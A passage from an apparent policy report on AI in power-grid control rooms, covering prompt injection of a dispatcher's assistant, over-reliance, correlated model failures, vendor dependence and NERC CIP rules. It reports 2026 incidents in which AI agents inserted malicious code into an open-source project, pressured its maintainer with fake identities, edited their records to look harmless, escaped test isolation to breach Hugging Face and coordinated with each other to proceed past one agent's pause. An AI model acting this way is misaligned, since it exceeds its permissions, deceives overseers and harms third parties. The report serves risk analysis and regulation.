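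The damage could go beyond the first action. According to Thapa and colleagues, the dispatcher's decision might change protection settings or the assumptions behind dispatch, putting stress on neighboring systems. Other tools might reuse the false information and delay the recovery. If a dispatcher asks a second assistant to check the first, it may read the same tampered page and give the same wrong answer.

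The scenario is an illustration, and nobody has reported it as an incident or run it as an experiment. The attack could fail at several points. The assistant has to retrieve the tampered page, and the dispatcher has to accept the result. The dispatcher could also run the proposed switching through the EMS, which works from live measurements and would show the second line at 600 megawatts. I expect most dispatchers would do this on a quiet day, which is presumably why the scenario takes place under stress.

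This path becomes dangerous at degree C, as in the scenario. At degree D the dispatcher may see only a yes-or-no prompt and have less to examine, and at degree E the attacker no longer has to fool a person. Degree B carries a different risk. Building an AI system often involves gathering sensor data in one place, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that an attacker who obtains that data could use it to plan a more targeted attack on the equipment.

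### Over-reliance and unapproved tools

The dispatcher in the CSIRO scenario was free to refuse the advice, but people tend to check a tool less after it has given good answers for months. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI does, and they also list the loss of manual skills as a risk.

Over-reliance can outweigh an improvement in the model. Suppose an assistant makes 20 suggestions a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong, or 73 a year. If Calder's dispatchers catch 90 percent of the bad ones, about 7 get through. A new version halves the error rate, so there are about 36 bad suggestions a year. But the dispatchers now trust the tool more and catch only half of them, so about 18 get through, more than twice as many as before.

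The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or a machine's vibration. That should help if staff have time for it. Over-reliance is dangerous from degree C upward and most dangerous at degree D, where the operator's whole safety case may depend on one person's approval.

Staff can also use AI tools that their employer never approved. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations. All but one organization reported unapproved AI use, and that one credited its early blocking of unapproved tools. One interviewee put usage at "close to 80 or 90% of people". The users included administrators with elevated permissions. Unapproved use continued after employers introduced official tools, so providing a reviewed assistant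 probably won't end it.

The interviewees mostly described people asking public chatbots questions. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no evidence of unapproved agents or safety-critical use, and observed no major incidents. But they interviewed mainly senior leaders, who may not know what field crews do on their own phones.

The route to physical harm is therefore inferred, but the inference takes only a few steps. An administrator might ask a public chatbot for a script that changes settings on several devices, then run it with the administrator's own permissions. The chatbot would then, in effect, be working at degree C. If something goes wrong, investigators may find no record of what the administrator asked or what the chatbot answered.

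### Actions nobody asked for

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. The agent's task was to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, and it had internet access so that it could download tools. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

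AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5. The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But the agent also took unsanctioned actions in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

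Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the incident in simulation. During long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

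This matters for any utility that plans to limit an agent by instruction. If Calder writes "never move a plant by more than 50 megawatts" into the agent's prompt, the agent will probably comply almost always, but the plant's own controls still need to reject any larger change. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such instructions would normally go in the prompt, not in a summary as theirs did, so an ordinary instruction might work better.

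They also found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad reasoning. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although human developers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. An agent on a grid might similarly dismiss an inconvenient meter reading as a faulty sensor. At degree D, the dispatcher would then see a plausible explanation next to the approve button.

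The behavior varied widely between models. In a second set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent, Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Astra usually stated that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might behave differently on a real network. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected a test of their alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend), which might partly explain their lower rates.

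In a more damaging incident the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to a security test with reduced safeguards, in which the agents were supposed to work on isolated machines. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck on such tasks found flaws in a shared internal service, reached the internet through it, and searched Hugging Face's systems for answers. They also used the service to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

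One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses the exchange to show that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents. Two agents in a control room could have the same problem if one reads the other's messages, even without an outside attacker.

Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and staff traced it to the test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The company suspended the tests after an outage in early July and resumed them on July 7. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19.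 A utility that relies on monitoring therefore also has to decide in advance who will stop the agent and on what evidence.

In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) writes that similar behavior inside a power grid could have been much worse. Booth is probably right about the consequences, but the incidents provide little evidence about how likely such behavior would be in a grid. In both tests, the agents were assigned to break into computers and lacked the safeguards that the developers' products have. The model behind most of the OpenAI incident was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their findings extend beyond security challenges.

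Some of the conditions could still arise at a utility. Suppose Calder tells its agent to clear the overload when the western plant is already at its minimum output. The agent may have no permitted way to do this, as with many of OpenAI's tasks. If the plants' controls enforce the limits, an agent at degree E can only fail and report the failure. If the limits exist only in its instructions, or if the agent has open-ended control at degree F, it might open a line or cut off customers to reach its goal. The OpenAI agents also reached systems they had no permission to use. An advisory system at degree C could therefore be dangerous if it runs on a machine with an exploitable path to the control network.

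Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a different hazard. In four security tests, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet, and it gained access to other organizations' systems. Utilities also use simulators to test software and train staff. If someone connects a test agent to the live EMS by mistake, the agent might open real breakers that it has good reason to think are simulated.

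Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. This suggests that such events are rare in the company's own work. Calder can't use the result to estimate a failure rate, because few of those transcripts are likely to resemble running a grid.

### Comparison with conventional automation and people

None of the incidents that AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 was a blackout. That is weak evidence that AI systems would be safe if connected to a grid, because few utilities seem to let a general-purpose model send commands to grid equipment.

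Conventional automation has contributed to large blackouts. During the 2003 blackout, a relay in Ohio treated heavy load and low voltage as a short circuit and disconnected a line that had no fault, which set off the fastest part of the cascade. All of South Australia lost power in September 2016 after storm damage caused a series of voltage dips and several wind farms cut their output because of a protection setting that the grid operator didn't know about. Supporters of AI can fairly argue that a new system shouldn't have to be perfect, since the existing ones aren't.

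This is a good reply for several of the failures above. Engineers have always had to deal with wrong numbers and outdated settings. Over-reliance isn't new either. In 2003, FirstEnergy's staff trusted an alarm screen that had stopped working. For these failures, a regulator can compare the AI system's record with that of the software and staff it would replace. But engineers could read the Ohio relay's setting afterwards and see why it had tripped. They may not be able to see why a large model acted as it did, and the agencies warn that this can lengthen recovery.

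Attackers can already manipulate people through text, and connecting an AI system lets them try the same on automation. A relay doesn't read text, so an attacker has to change its settings or falsify its measurements, which usually takes some access to the equipment or its network. An assistant that reads a vendor's advisories might be misled by anyone who can edit them. A forged advisory could fool a dispatcher too, but a dispatcher who finds it odd can phone the vendor, while an agent at degree E may act on it within five minutes.

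The clearest difference between an AI agent and conventional automation is that the agent looks for another route when something blocks it. A badly set relay only repeats the same mistake. Employees also sometimes work around rules, and utilities manage that risk with interviews, background checks, limited permissions and the threat of dismissal. But an agent has no job to lose, and Mythos 5 gave good answers in an interview and then attacked anyway. Of these measures, only limited permissions should work about as well on an agent as on a person, as long as the agent can't get around them.

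## What happens when many utilities depend on a few AI developers

Grid operators keep spare generation ready in case a large power plant suddenly goes offline, so a grid can usually absorb one utility's mistake. It has much less protection against many utilities making the same mistake at once, which could happen if their control rooms all use the same developer's model.

Suppose 40 operators each run an AI agent, and on any given day each agent has a 1 percent chance of a fault that takes 100 megawatts of generation offline. The average daily loss is 40 × 0.01 × 100, or 40 megawatts. If the agents fail independently, at most one operator has a fault on about 94 percent of days, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in 100 billion. If all 40 use the same model and the fault is in the model, the average is still 40 megawatts, but the grid loses 4,000 megawatts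 on one day in 100 and nothing on the rest. A regulator who reviewed the operators one at a time would find the same 1 percent risk at each in both cases.

Utilities can share a model without knowing it, because Calder and its neighbors may buy from different vendors that build on the same developer's model. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that a handful of companies build the models other sectors depend on and train them on substantially overlapping data. It cites a warning from NIST that such an "algorithmic monoculture" can make failures correlated. ARI wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the concentration is hard to dispute.

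Buying from different developers may help less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

### How fast the frequency would fall

If all 40 operators lose their 100 megawatts at the same instant, the frequency starts to fall at a rate that engineers can estimate with a short formula:

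rate of fall = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, 60 hertz, and ΔP is the lost generation, 4 gigawatts. S is the total rated capacity of the generators online, 100 gigavolt-amperes (GVA), which are close enough to gigawatts for this purpose. H is the inertia constant, 4 seconds, which is how long the energy in the spinning generators could supply their full rated output. The equation includes a 2 because that energy depends on the square of the speed, so slowing down by 1 percent releases about 2 percent of it.

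The frequency would fall at 60 × 4 / (2 × 4 × 100), or 0.3 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 59.5 hertz in about 1.7 seconds, which is around the level where relays in parts of North America start cutting off customers. The loss of one operator would lower the frequency by only 0.0075 hertz per second. At that rate it would take more than a minute to reach 59.5 hertz, and governors would have stopped the fall long before then.

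Motors and governors would also slow the larger fall, and batteries can add power in under a second. If these responses grow at a steady rate until they replace all 4,000 megawatts, the frequency falls half as far as it would have in the same time without them. To keep it above 59.5 hertz, they would have to replace the full amount within about 3.3 seconds. Batteries are fast enough, but governors alone may not be, because the frequency in NERC's western example kept falling for about ten seconds.

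The size of the loss matters as well as its speed. Texas, whose grid on a busy day is about as large as the one in this example, plans for a sudden loss of roughly 2,800 megawatts, about the output of its two largest nuclear units. A loss of 4,000 megawatts is more than 40 percent larger.

The example assumes that all 40 losses happen within a second or two. If a faulty agent instructs a gas plant to produce 100 megawatts less, the plant usually takes minutes to reduce its output, and automatic generation control can raise output elsewhere in the meantime. To cause an instant loss, the fault would have to open breakers or shut off batteries, wind farms or solar farms, which can stop in well under a second. The fault would also have to be triggered everywhere at once, for example by a shared five-minute dispatch clock or a dip in frequency that every agent detects.

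Germany once had a similar problem with ordinary automation. Its rules required small solar installations to disconnect if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz, slightly above the European standard of 50. This was harmless while there were few installations. But by about 2011, a single disturbance could have disconnected several gigawatts of solar power, more than the 3 gigawatts of fast reserve in continental Europe. The government ordered a refit of roughly 300,000 installations. Testing the devices individually would not have revealed the problem, because each one worked as designed.

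### Updates and outages that hit many customers at once

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. No large blackout followed, but the failure shows how far one supplier's mistake can spread before anyone stops it. An agent at degree E would create the same kind of dependence much closer to the generators.

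An attacker can also use a developer's software releases to reach many customers at once. In July 2025, according to ARI, someone inserted malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

After a bad update, the agent may keep sending wrong commands, as in the frequency example. During an outage it sends none, so the plants can hold their last settings while automatic generation control keeps running. An outage becomes dangerous if the operator's fallback, the conventional automation or manual procedure that takes over, no longer works or the staff are out of practice with it. Forty control rooms would then have the same problem on the same day, and the neighbors Calder normally phones for help would be dealing with it too.

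Several developers can also be down at the same time. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) described as unusual. According to *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error for its first disruption that day, which lasted about 34 minutes, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, or 42 five-minute dispatch intervals.

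No public information confirms a common cause, so the outages may have been a coincidence. But Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed a failure at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies evidently rely on that center too. If Calder wants a second developer as a backup, it should ask where both developers run their models.

The data centers depend on the grid in turn, as Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing*, which calls for resilience measures before AI becomes too hard to remove. ARI writes that most AI data centers have only short-term backup power, and that even a center with power can't serve anyone if its fiber links are cut. Calder could therefore lose its remotely hosted agent during a long blackout, while its staff are trying to restart the grid. The data centers can also be targets in a war, and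 ARI reports that Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

### Agents that work against each other

Separately owned agents can cause trouble even when each works correctly. Suppose the line with a limit of 500 megawatts is again carrying 525, and both Calder and a neighboring utility have agents that can relieve it. Each agent makes a change that lowers the flow by 30 megawatts, expecting it to fall to 495. Because both act, it falls to 465.

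Five minutes later, both agents detect 35 megawatts of spare room. Their changes moved generation to more expensive plants, so each agent undoes its own change, again expecting a flow of 495 megawatts. Because both do this at once, the flow returns to 525. It could alternate between the two levels indefinitely, overloading the line every ten minutes, even though neither agent has broken the limits on its commands. If both utilities use the same model, the agents are more likely to act at the same time and choose the same fix.

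Engineers can prevent this problem by putting one company in charge of each line or having the agents act in turn. Neighboring grid operators such as PJM and MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, already have an agreement for managing the lines they both affect. But someone has to notice that two new agents need such an agreement, and each vendor may be unaware of what the other has sold.

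Similar conflicts have occurred inside a single company. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud service disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of a day. Two copies of the same program maintained the network addresses of an important database. One copy was running late and put an old list of addresses into use. The other then deleted that list because it was out of date, which left the database with no address.

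### RAND's model of a grid with many AI users

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues adapted a 2020 game-theory model to simulate what happens to a grid as more of the companies on it use AI. RAND, a research organization, published their working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, in January 2025.

The players are generators, which decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which decide how much demand to serve. Generators gain from lower costs and aggregators from serving more demand. All of them incur a penalty when total production and consumption don't match. Social welfare is the aggregators' benefits minus the generators' costs and the penalty. On each turn the simulation picks one player at random and lets it change its decision, unless a communications fault has cut that player off.

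Players usually choose well, but not always. The probability that a player picks action a is:

probability of a = exp(T × u(a)) / (sum of exp(T × u) over every action on the player's menu)

The payoff from action a is u(a), and T sets how strongly the player favors good payoffs. With a high T, the player almost always takes the best action, but rare mistakes still matter over many turns. Suppose the menu has one good action and one terrible one, and T × u is 7 lower for the terrible one. The player picks the terrible action about once in 1,100 turns. If such players take 100 turns in total in a simulation, the chance that at least one of them picks it is about 9 percent. Over 1,000 turns, the chance is about 60 percent.

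Tapia and colleagues tested four ways of representing AI, each separately. In the first, AI users could consider every possible action, while other players could only make small changes to their current decision. In the other three, AI users got more turns, lost communications half as often, or had a higher T. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each level of adoption.

The wider menu of moves was the only one that caused trouble, and it did so when many players used it. With few AI users, it helped the grid reach the best outcome faster, but as more players adopted it, more simulations fell into a much worse state that was hard to leave. An AI user with the wider menu occasionally made a very large bad move, and the next players often couldn't make up for it because they might be the wrong type of player, already at their limits, or about to make their own mistake. Players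 with a narrow menu made only small mistakes, which others could correct.

The paper gives three conditions for this harm: AI users can take unconstrained actions, make up a large share of the players, and have some chance of making inefficient decisions. When the researchers limited AI users to small changes as well, the collapse disappeared, but welfare settled below the level it reached with a few unrestricted AI users.

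The model is much simpler than a real grid, with no overloaded lines or cascading failures. It represents AI as a larger set of actions to choose from, and its results depend heavily on the assumption that people consider only small changes. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the 2020 paper they built on, and they warn that a different algorithm might behave differently. Because the players choose separately, the model also leaves out shared failure, which would probably make things worse.

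Even so, the result is a reason for Calder to consider the size of each command as well as the error rate. If the plants' own controls reject any change above 50 megawatts, a bad command is small enough for others to offset. Open-ended control at degree F has no such limit, and it becomes more dangerous as more of Calder's neighbors adopt it.

### When a model changes, costs more or disappears

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company had to disable both models for every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this was because Anthropic couldn't reliably check customers' nationality in real time. Access returned on July 1, nearly three weeks later.

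Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company thought the finding was too narrow to justify a recall, but it complied. A utility that relied on either model would have lost access to it within hours, and no contract with its vendor could have prevented that. Calder might have switched to one of Anthropic's older models, which stayed available, but only if it had already tested its agent with one. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was under pressure in the same period to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Having a second American developer as a backup might therefore have offered little protection, especially to a Canadian utility on the same eastern grid.

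Even when a model is available, a customer who asks for it may get work from another. When Fable 5 came back, some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, went to the older Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company. This matters little for summarizing emails, but if an operator has tested one model for control-room use, those tests don't cover its substitute.

A supplier can also use a utility's dependence to raise its prices. Suppose replacing its agent would cost Calder $3 million, including integration, testing and training. Over a five-year contract, the supplier could charge almost $600,000 a year more than a rival, and Calder still wouldn't save money by switching. A regulated utility may also be able to pass the increase on to its customers, which gives it less reason to resist. Bain & Company's *Resilience by Design* (2026) cites a Zapier survey of more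 than 500 US executives. Of those who had tried to move to another AI vendor, 58 percent said the move had failed or taken far more effort than expected. The survey wasn't about utilities, and Zapier benefits from such worries because it sells software that connects business applications. For now, competition between developers probably makes price a smaller problem than sudden withdrawal.

Dependence can also weaken the regulator. A regulator that finds a serious flaw in a model used by one utility can order that utility to switch it off. But if 40 control rooms rely on the model and have let their older tools and skills decline, the same order might put the grid at risk. The developer could then gain influence over the regulator's decision without threatening anyone.

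Running an open-weight model on the utility's own machines removes much of this leverage, but it doesn't remove shared flaws, since 40 operators can all download the same model. Each operator can choose when to update, though, so a bad new version is less likely to reach them all on the same day.

### Whether a few strong suppliers would be safer

Supporters of large developers can reply that relying on small vendors or in-house systems is worse. A small vendor may have no security team working at night, and a rural utility that builds its own system may have nobody who fully understands it. Anthropic says that it and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Few small suppliers could pay for that much testing. A large developer can also learn from a fault at one customer and fix it for all the others.

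This reply is right about the average loss. Suppose that, in the example at the start of this section, one excellent supplier replaces 40 mediocre ones and cuts the chance of a fault from 1 percent a day to 0.1 percent. The average loss falls from 40 megawatts a day to 4. But all 40 operators now fail together, so the grid loses 4,000 megawatts about once every three years. The mediocre suppliers would have faults more often, but they would fail independently, so they would almost never cause a loss near that size. Most people would never notice their faults, because a grid can routinely replace 100 megawatts.

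The strong supplier is therefore the better choice where people or other software can catch an error before it reaches the equipment, as with most uses at degrees A to C. For agents at degree E, a good safety record at each utility isn't enough. Staggered updates can help, and CrowdStrike adopted them after its 2024 failure. If a vendor updates four of the 40 operators first, a fault that shows up immediately causes a loss of 400 megawatts, and the frequency starts to fall at 0.03 hertz per second instead of 0.3. Staggering doesn't help with a flaw that stays hidden until an ice storm triggers it everywhere.

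A utility cannot see how many others use the same model. A regulator that already collects inventories, as New York's does, could ask utilities for each system's developer, model version and hosting location, and how many megawatts it can change without approval. Adding up those megawatts for each model would show whether one fault could cause a larger loss than grid operators plan for.

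## What existing security and safety standards require

Calder's control room is already subject to security rules, most of which predate modern AI. The NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for companies that run the North American bulk power system. In the United States, NERC writes the standards and FERC approves them, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. FERC (2026) counts 1,673 US entities that must comply.

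Utilities also use standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and guidance from NIST and CISA. A company must follow these only where a contract, a regulator or a law requires it.

| Framework | What it covers | Status for a US transmission company |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Cybersecurity of the bulk power system | Mandatory |
| IEC 62443 | Cybersecurity of industrial control systems | Voluntary, though buyers often write it into contracts |
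| NIST SP 800-82 | Security of OT in general | Voluntary |
| CISA's zero trust guide, April 2026 | Access to OT systems | Voluntary |
| Joint guidance from CISA and partner agencies, December 2025 | AI in OT | Voluntary |
| IEC 61508 | Reliability of automatic safety functions | Voluntary, though common in contracts for gas and chemical plants |

The Transportation Security Administration has imposed cybersecurity directives on operators of major US gas pipelines since 2021. The main federal law on water utility security, passed in 2018, requires risk assessments and emergency plans but no technical controls.

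### The 15-minute test

The NERC CIP standards cover a programmable device if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the bulk power system within 15 minutes. They call such a device a BES Cyber Asset. BES stands for bulk electric system, roughly the equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, including larger power plants.

The 15 minutes start when the device fails to do its job or does the wrong thing, not when an attacker gets in. A poisoned model could carry a hidden trigger for months and still meet the test if the grid was harmed within 15 minutes of the model acting on it. The company also has to ignore redundancy when it judges the harm, so Calder probably can't avoid the rules by pointing out that its older dispatch software would take over from the agent.

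The test separates real-time systems from planning systems but misses delayed harm. Suppose an engineer uses an AI tool to draft the settings for a protection relay, then loads them a week later. The relay meets the test, but the tool does not, because its mistake does not affect the grid within 15 minutes. A bad relay setting can still help cause a blackout, as one did in Ohio in 2003.

### High, medium and low impact

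A company sorts its covered systems into three classes. According to FERC (2026), this is meant to match the security requirements to the harm that loss, compromise or misuse could cause.

The high-impact class includes the control centers of the largest companies. For a balancing authority, the threshold is 3,000 megawatts of generation in one connected network. The medium-impact class includes power plants of at least 1,500 megawatts and substations at 500 kilovolts. Any other covered system is low impact. Calder's customers use 4,000 megawatts on average, so its control center is almost certainly high impact.

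### Duties for high and medium impact systems

CIP-005 requires an electronic perimeter around the covered systems. Traffic may cross it only at identified access points, and only if the company has documented a reason. Staff who log in from outside must pass through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in at least two ways (multi-factor authentication).

That login rule doesn't clearly apply to an AI agent. NERC's long-standing definition of interactive remote access covers access that a person starts and excludes communication between systems. An agent that connects from a developer's servers looks more like communication between systems, even though it may choose its actions much as a person would. FERC's Order No. 919, issued in March 2026, revises the definition, so Calder's lawyers should check how the new wording treats agents.

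Another part of CIP-005 fits agents better. It requires a company to be able to see when a vendor has an active remote connection and to cut it off. This includes connections between systems, so Calder would need a way to disconnect its vendor's agent whether or not anyone had considered AI.

CIP-013 requires a company to have a plan for the security risks of what it buys, including how vendors will report incidents and vulnerabilities and how the company will check that software is genuine. The duty falls on Calder, not on the vendor. Because the AI developer supplies the vendor, Calder would have to ask the vendor to pass the same terms on to the developer.

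Under CIP-004, people need a background check covering seven years of criminal history before they get access to a high- or medium-impact system. The company grants access based on need and removes it when someone leaves. The criminal history check can't be applied to an AI agent, but the developer's engineers can change what the agent does, and Calder would have to decide whether that gives them access to its control systems.

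Outside the CIP series, NERC also requires the people in a balancing authority's real-time positions to hold a NERC certificate, which an agent can't obtain. Automatic generation control has no certificate either, so Calder could probably treat an agent at degree E as a tool that the certified dispatcher is responsible for. That argument is much weaker at degree F, where the agent rather than the dispatcher decides what to do.

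### How three AI tools would fare

The A-to-F scale used here measures what a system can do to the grid. The CIP classes also depend on timing, so the two don't always match.

| Tool | Degree of access | Probable treatment under CIP |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud forecaster for tomorrow's demand | B | Fails the 15-minute test, so not covered |
| Cloud forecaster that feeds five-minute dispatch | B | Covered, high impact |
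| Control-room assistant | C | Disputed |
| Calder's agent | E | Covered, high impact |

The two forecasters could run the same model. If the next-day forecast disappears at noon, staff have hours to produce another, but if a wrong forecast goes straight into dispatch, power plants respond within minutes. In both cases, Calder's perimeter rules apply to the link that carries live readings out to the cloud.

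The assistant is the hardest to classify, but Calder should treat it as covered if its dispatchers will rely on it in an emergency. NERC's guidance for sorting systems counts alarms and other aids to situational awareness among the functions to examine, and an assistant that decides which alarms a dispatcher sees first does a similar job. A vendor could argue that the assistant is exempt because it only gives advice, which a dispatcher can refuse, but an alarm screen doesn't move any equipment either. The alarm failure at FirstEnergy in 2003 showed how much can depend on such a tool.

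Calder's duties also depend on where the assistant runs and what it reads. If Calder installs it on a server inside the electronic perimeter, many of the same duties apply to that server whether or not it meets the 15-minute test. If the assistant reads network diagrams or security settings, it handles protected information, and Calder must control who and what can see it.

Calder's agent easily meets the test, because commands sent to the wrong plants would worsen the overload, probably within one five-minute interval. A vendor might argue that only the gateway at Calder's end is a covered device and that the remote model merely supplies it with data. An auditor could reply that misuse of the model would affect the power plants just as quickly. The vendor's argument would be stronger if the gateway checked each command against its own limits and rejected unsafe ones.

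### Changes that the configuration record misses

CIP-010 requires a baseline, or record of the approved configuration, for each high- and medium-impact system. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, installed software and versions, custom software, open network ports and security patches. Calder must authorize any change to these items and check that the system's security controls still work afterward. For a high-impact system, it must also test each change before making it and look for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days.

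A developer can change a hosted model without altering anything on that list. Suppose an update makes the agent prefer to move gas plants instead of batteries. The software at Calder's end keeps the same version number and open ports, so the next 35-day check finds nothing, although the agent now responds differently to the same overload. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes this gap and lists other changes that can alter a tool's behavior, including new prompts, data sources, permissions and vendor features. The firm sells compliance advice, but the gap follows from what the baseline contains.

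Running the model on Calder's own machines would help, since a new model file would probably count as new software, but an edited prompt or a new set of manuals might still go unrecorded. CIP-010 lets companies record more than the minimum, so Calder can close most of this gap by adding the model version, the prompt, the data sources and the agent's permissions to its baseline.

### Cloud hosting

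The CIP standards were developed for equipment that a company could lock in a room. They require a high-impact system to have vetted staff, a hardware inventory and a physical perimeter with controlled entry. Calder's vendor proposes using the cloud for real-time control. A cloud provider may move a customer's work among many servers, in buildings where Calder can't inspect the doors or choose the technicians. The standards don't expressly forbid this use of the cloud, but a company would struggle to produce the evidence that an auditor expects.

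NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) reviews whether the CIP standards keep up with new risks. NERC staff list AI among the main areas where cloud systems are spreading in grid operations. They see benefits in the cloud, such as redundancy and better detection of attacks, and recommended raising NERC's project on cloud rules from medium to high priority. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes one proposal for a parallel "100-series" of more flexible standards for cloud and third-party systems.

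These rules are probably years away. According to Buchanan's *CIP Roadmap* (2026), a presentation by a NERC manager, the cloud project was still taking informal comments in the summer of 2026. For comparison, drafting of the virtualization standards began in 2016. NERC sent them to FERC in July 2024, FERC approved them in March 2026, and compliance becomes mandatory in July 2028. A developer may replace its leading model many times in the four years between filing and compliance.

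### What FERC's virtualization order changes

Virtualization lets one physical computer work as several separate computers, each with its own operating system. It is common in office IT, but the older CIP standards were hard to apply to it because they were written for systems that each had their own hardware. In Order No. 919, FERC approved 11 revised standards that let companies use virtualization without requiring it. Companies can adopt them early, from late November 2026.

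The order's effects on AI are mostly unintended. NERC told FERC that the new standards broaden change management beyond a fixed baseline because virtual systems change too often for one. Calder could therefore treat a new model version as a change that needs approval, but the standards don't clearly require this, because they set security objectives and leave much of the method to each company.

The order also changes how companies get exceptions. Until now, a company that couldn't meet certain requirements for technical reasons had to apply for approval and explain what it would do instead. Under the new standards, a company can decide for itself that a system can't do what is required. NERC's example is a sealed "black box" device with few settings. An AI product that truly can't produce the required security logs might also qualify.

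FERC worried that nobody would know how often companies used this exception. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria, to make companies report each use along with their alternative protection, and to send the commission totals every year. But it didn't require approval in advance, so a regulator might not learn that a utility had used the exception for an AI system until the system was running.

The order does not address the cloud problem. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment and control-room software, asked FERC to address cloud deployment explicitly, but the commission said this was outside the scope of the proceeding.

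### Most equipment is outside the stricter classes

The strictest CIP duties cover a shrinking share of the grid. NERC writes that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the medium- and high-impact classes. This is partly because many small wind, solar and battery sites are replacing a few large plants. FERC (2026) also notes that most covered systems are low impact and face fewer requirements.

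The requirements for configuration baselines and supplier plans don't apply to low-impact systems. A small solar plant can therefore buy an AI controller and let the vendor update it every week without breaking either rule. But since April 1, 2026, according to Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities*, companies have had to manage how vendors connect to their low-impact systems. FERC approved further low-impact controls in March 2026. Multi-factor authentication is still only suggested at this level, but NERC's staff want to require it for remote access.

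The CIP standards don't cover some equipment and companies. NERC's roadmap lists electric vehicle chargers, large loads such as data centers, and companies that pool small resources. An AI system could control 250 megawatts of home batteries without any CIP requirements applying, while a 100-megawatt gas plant on a transmission line would be subject to at least the low-impact requirements.

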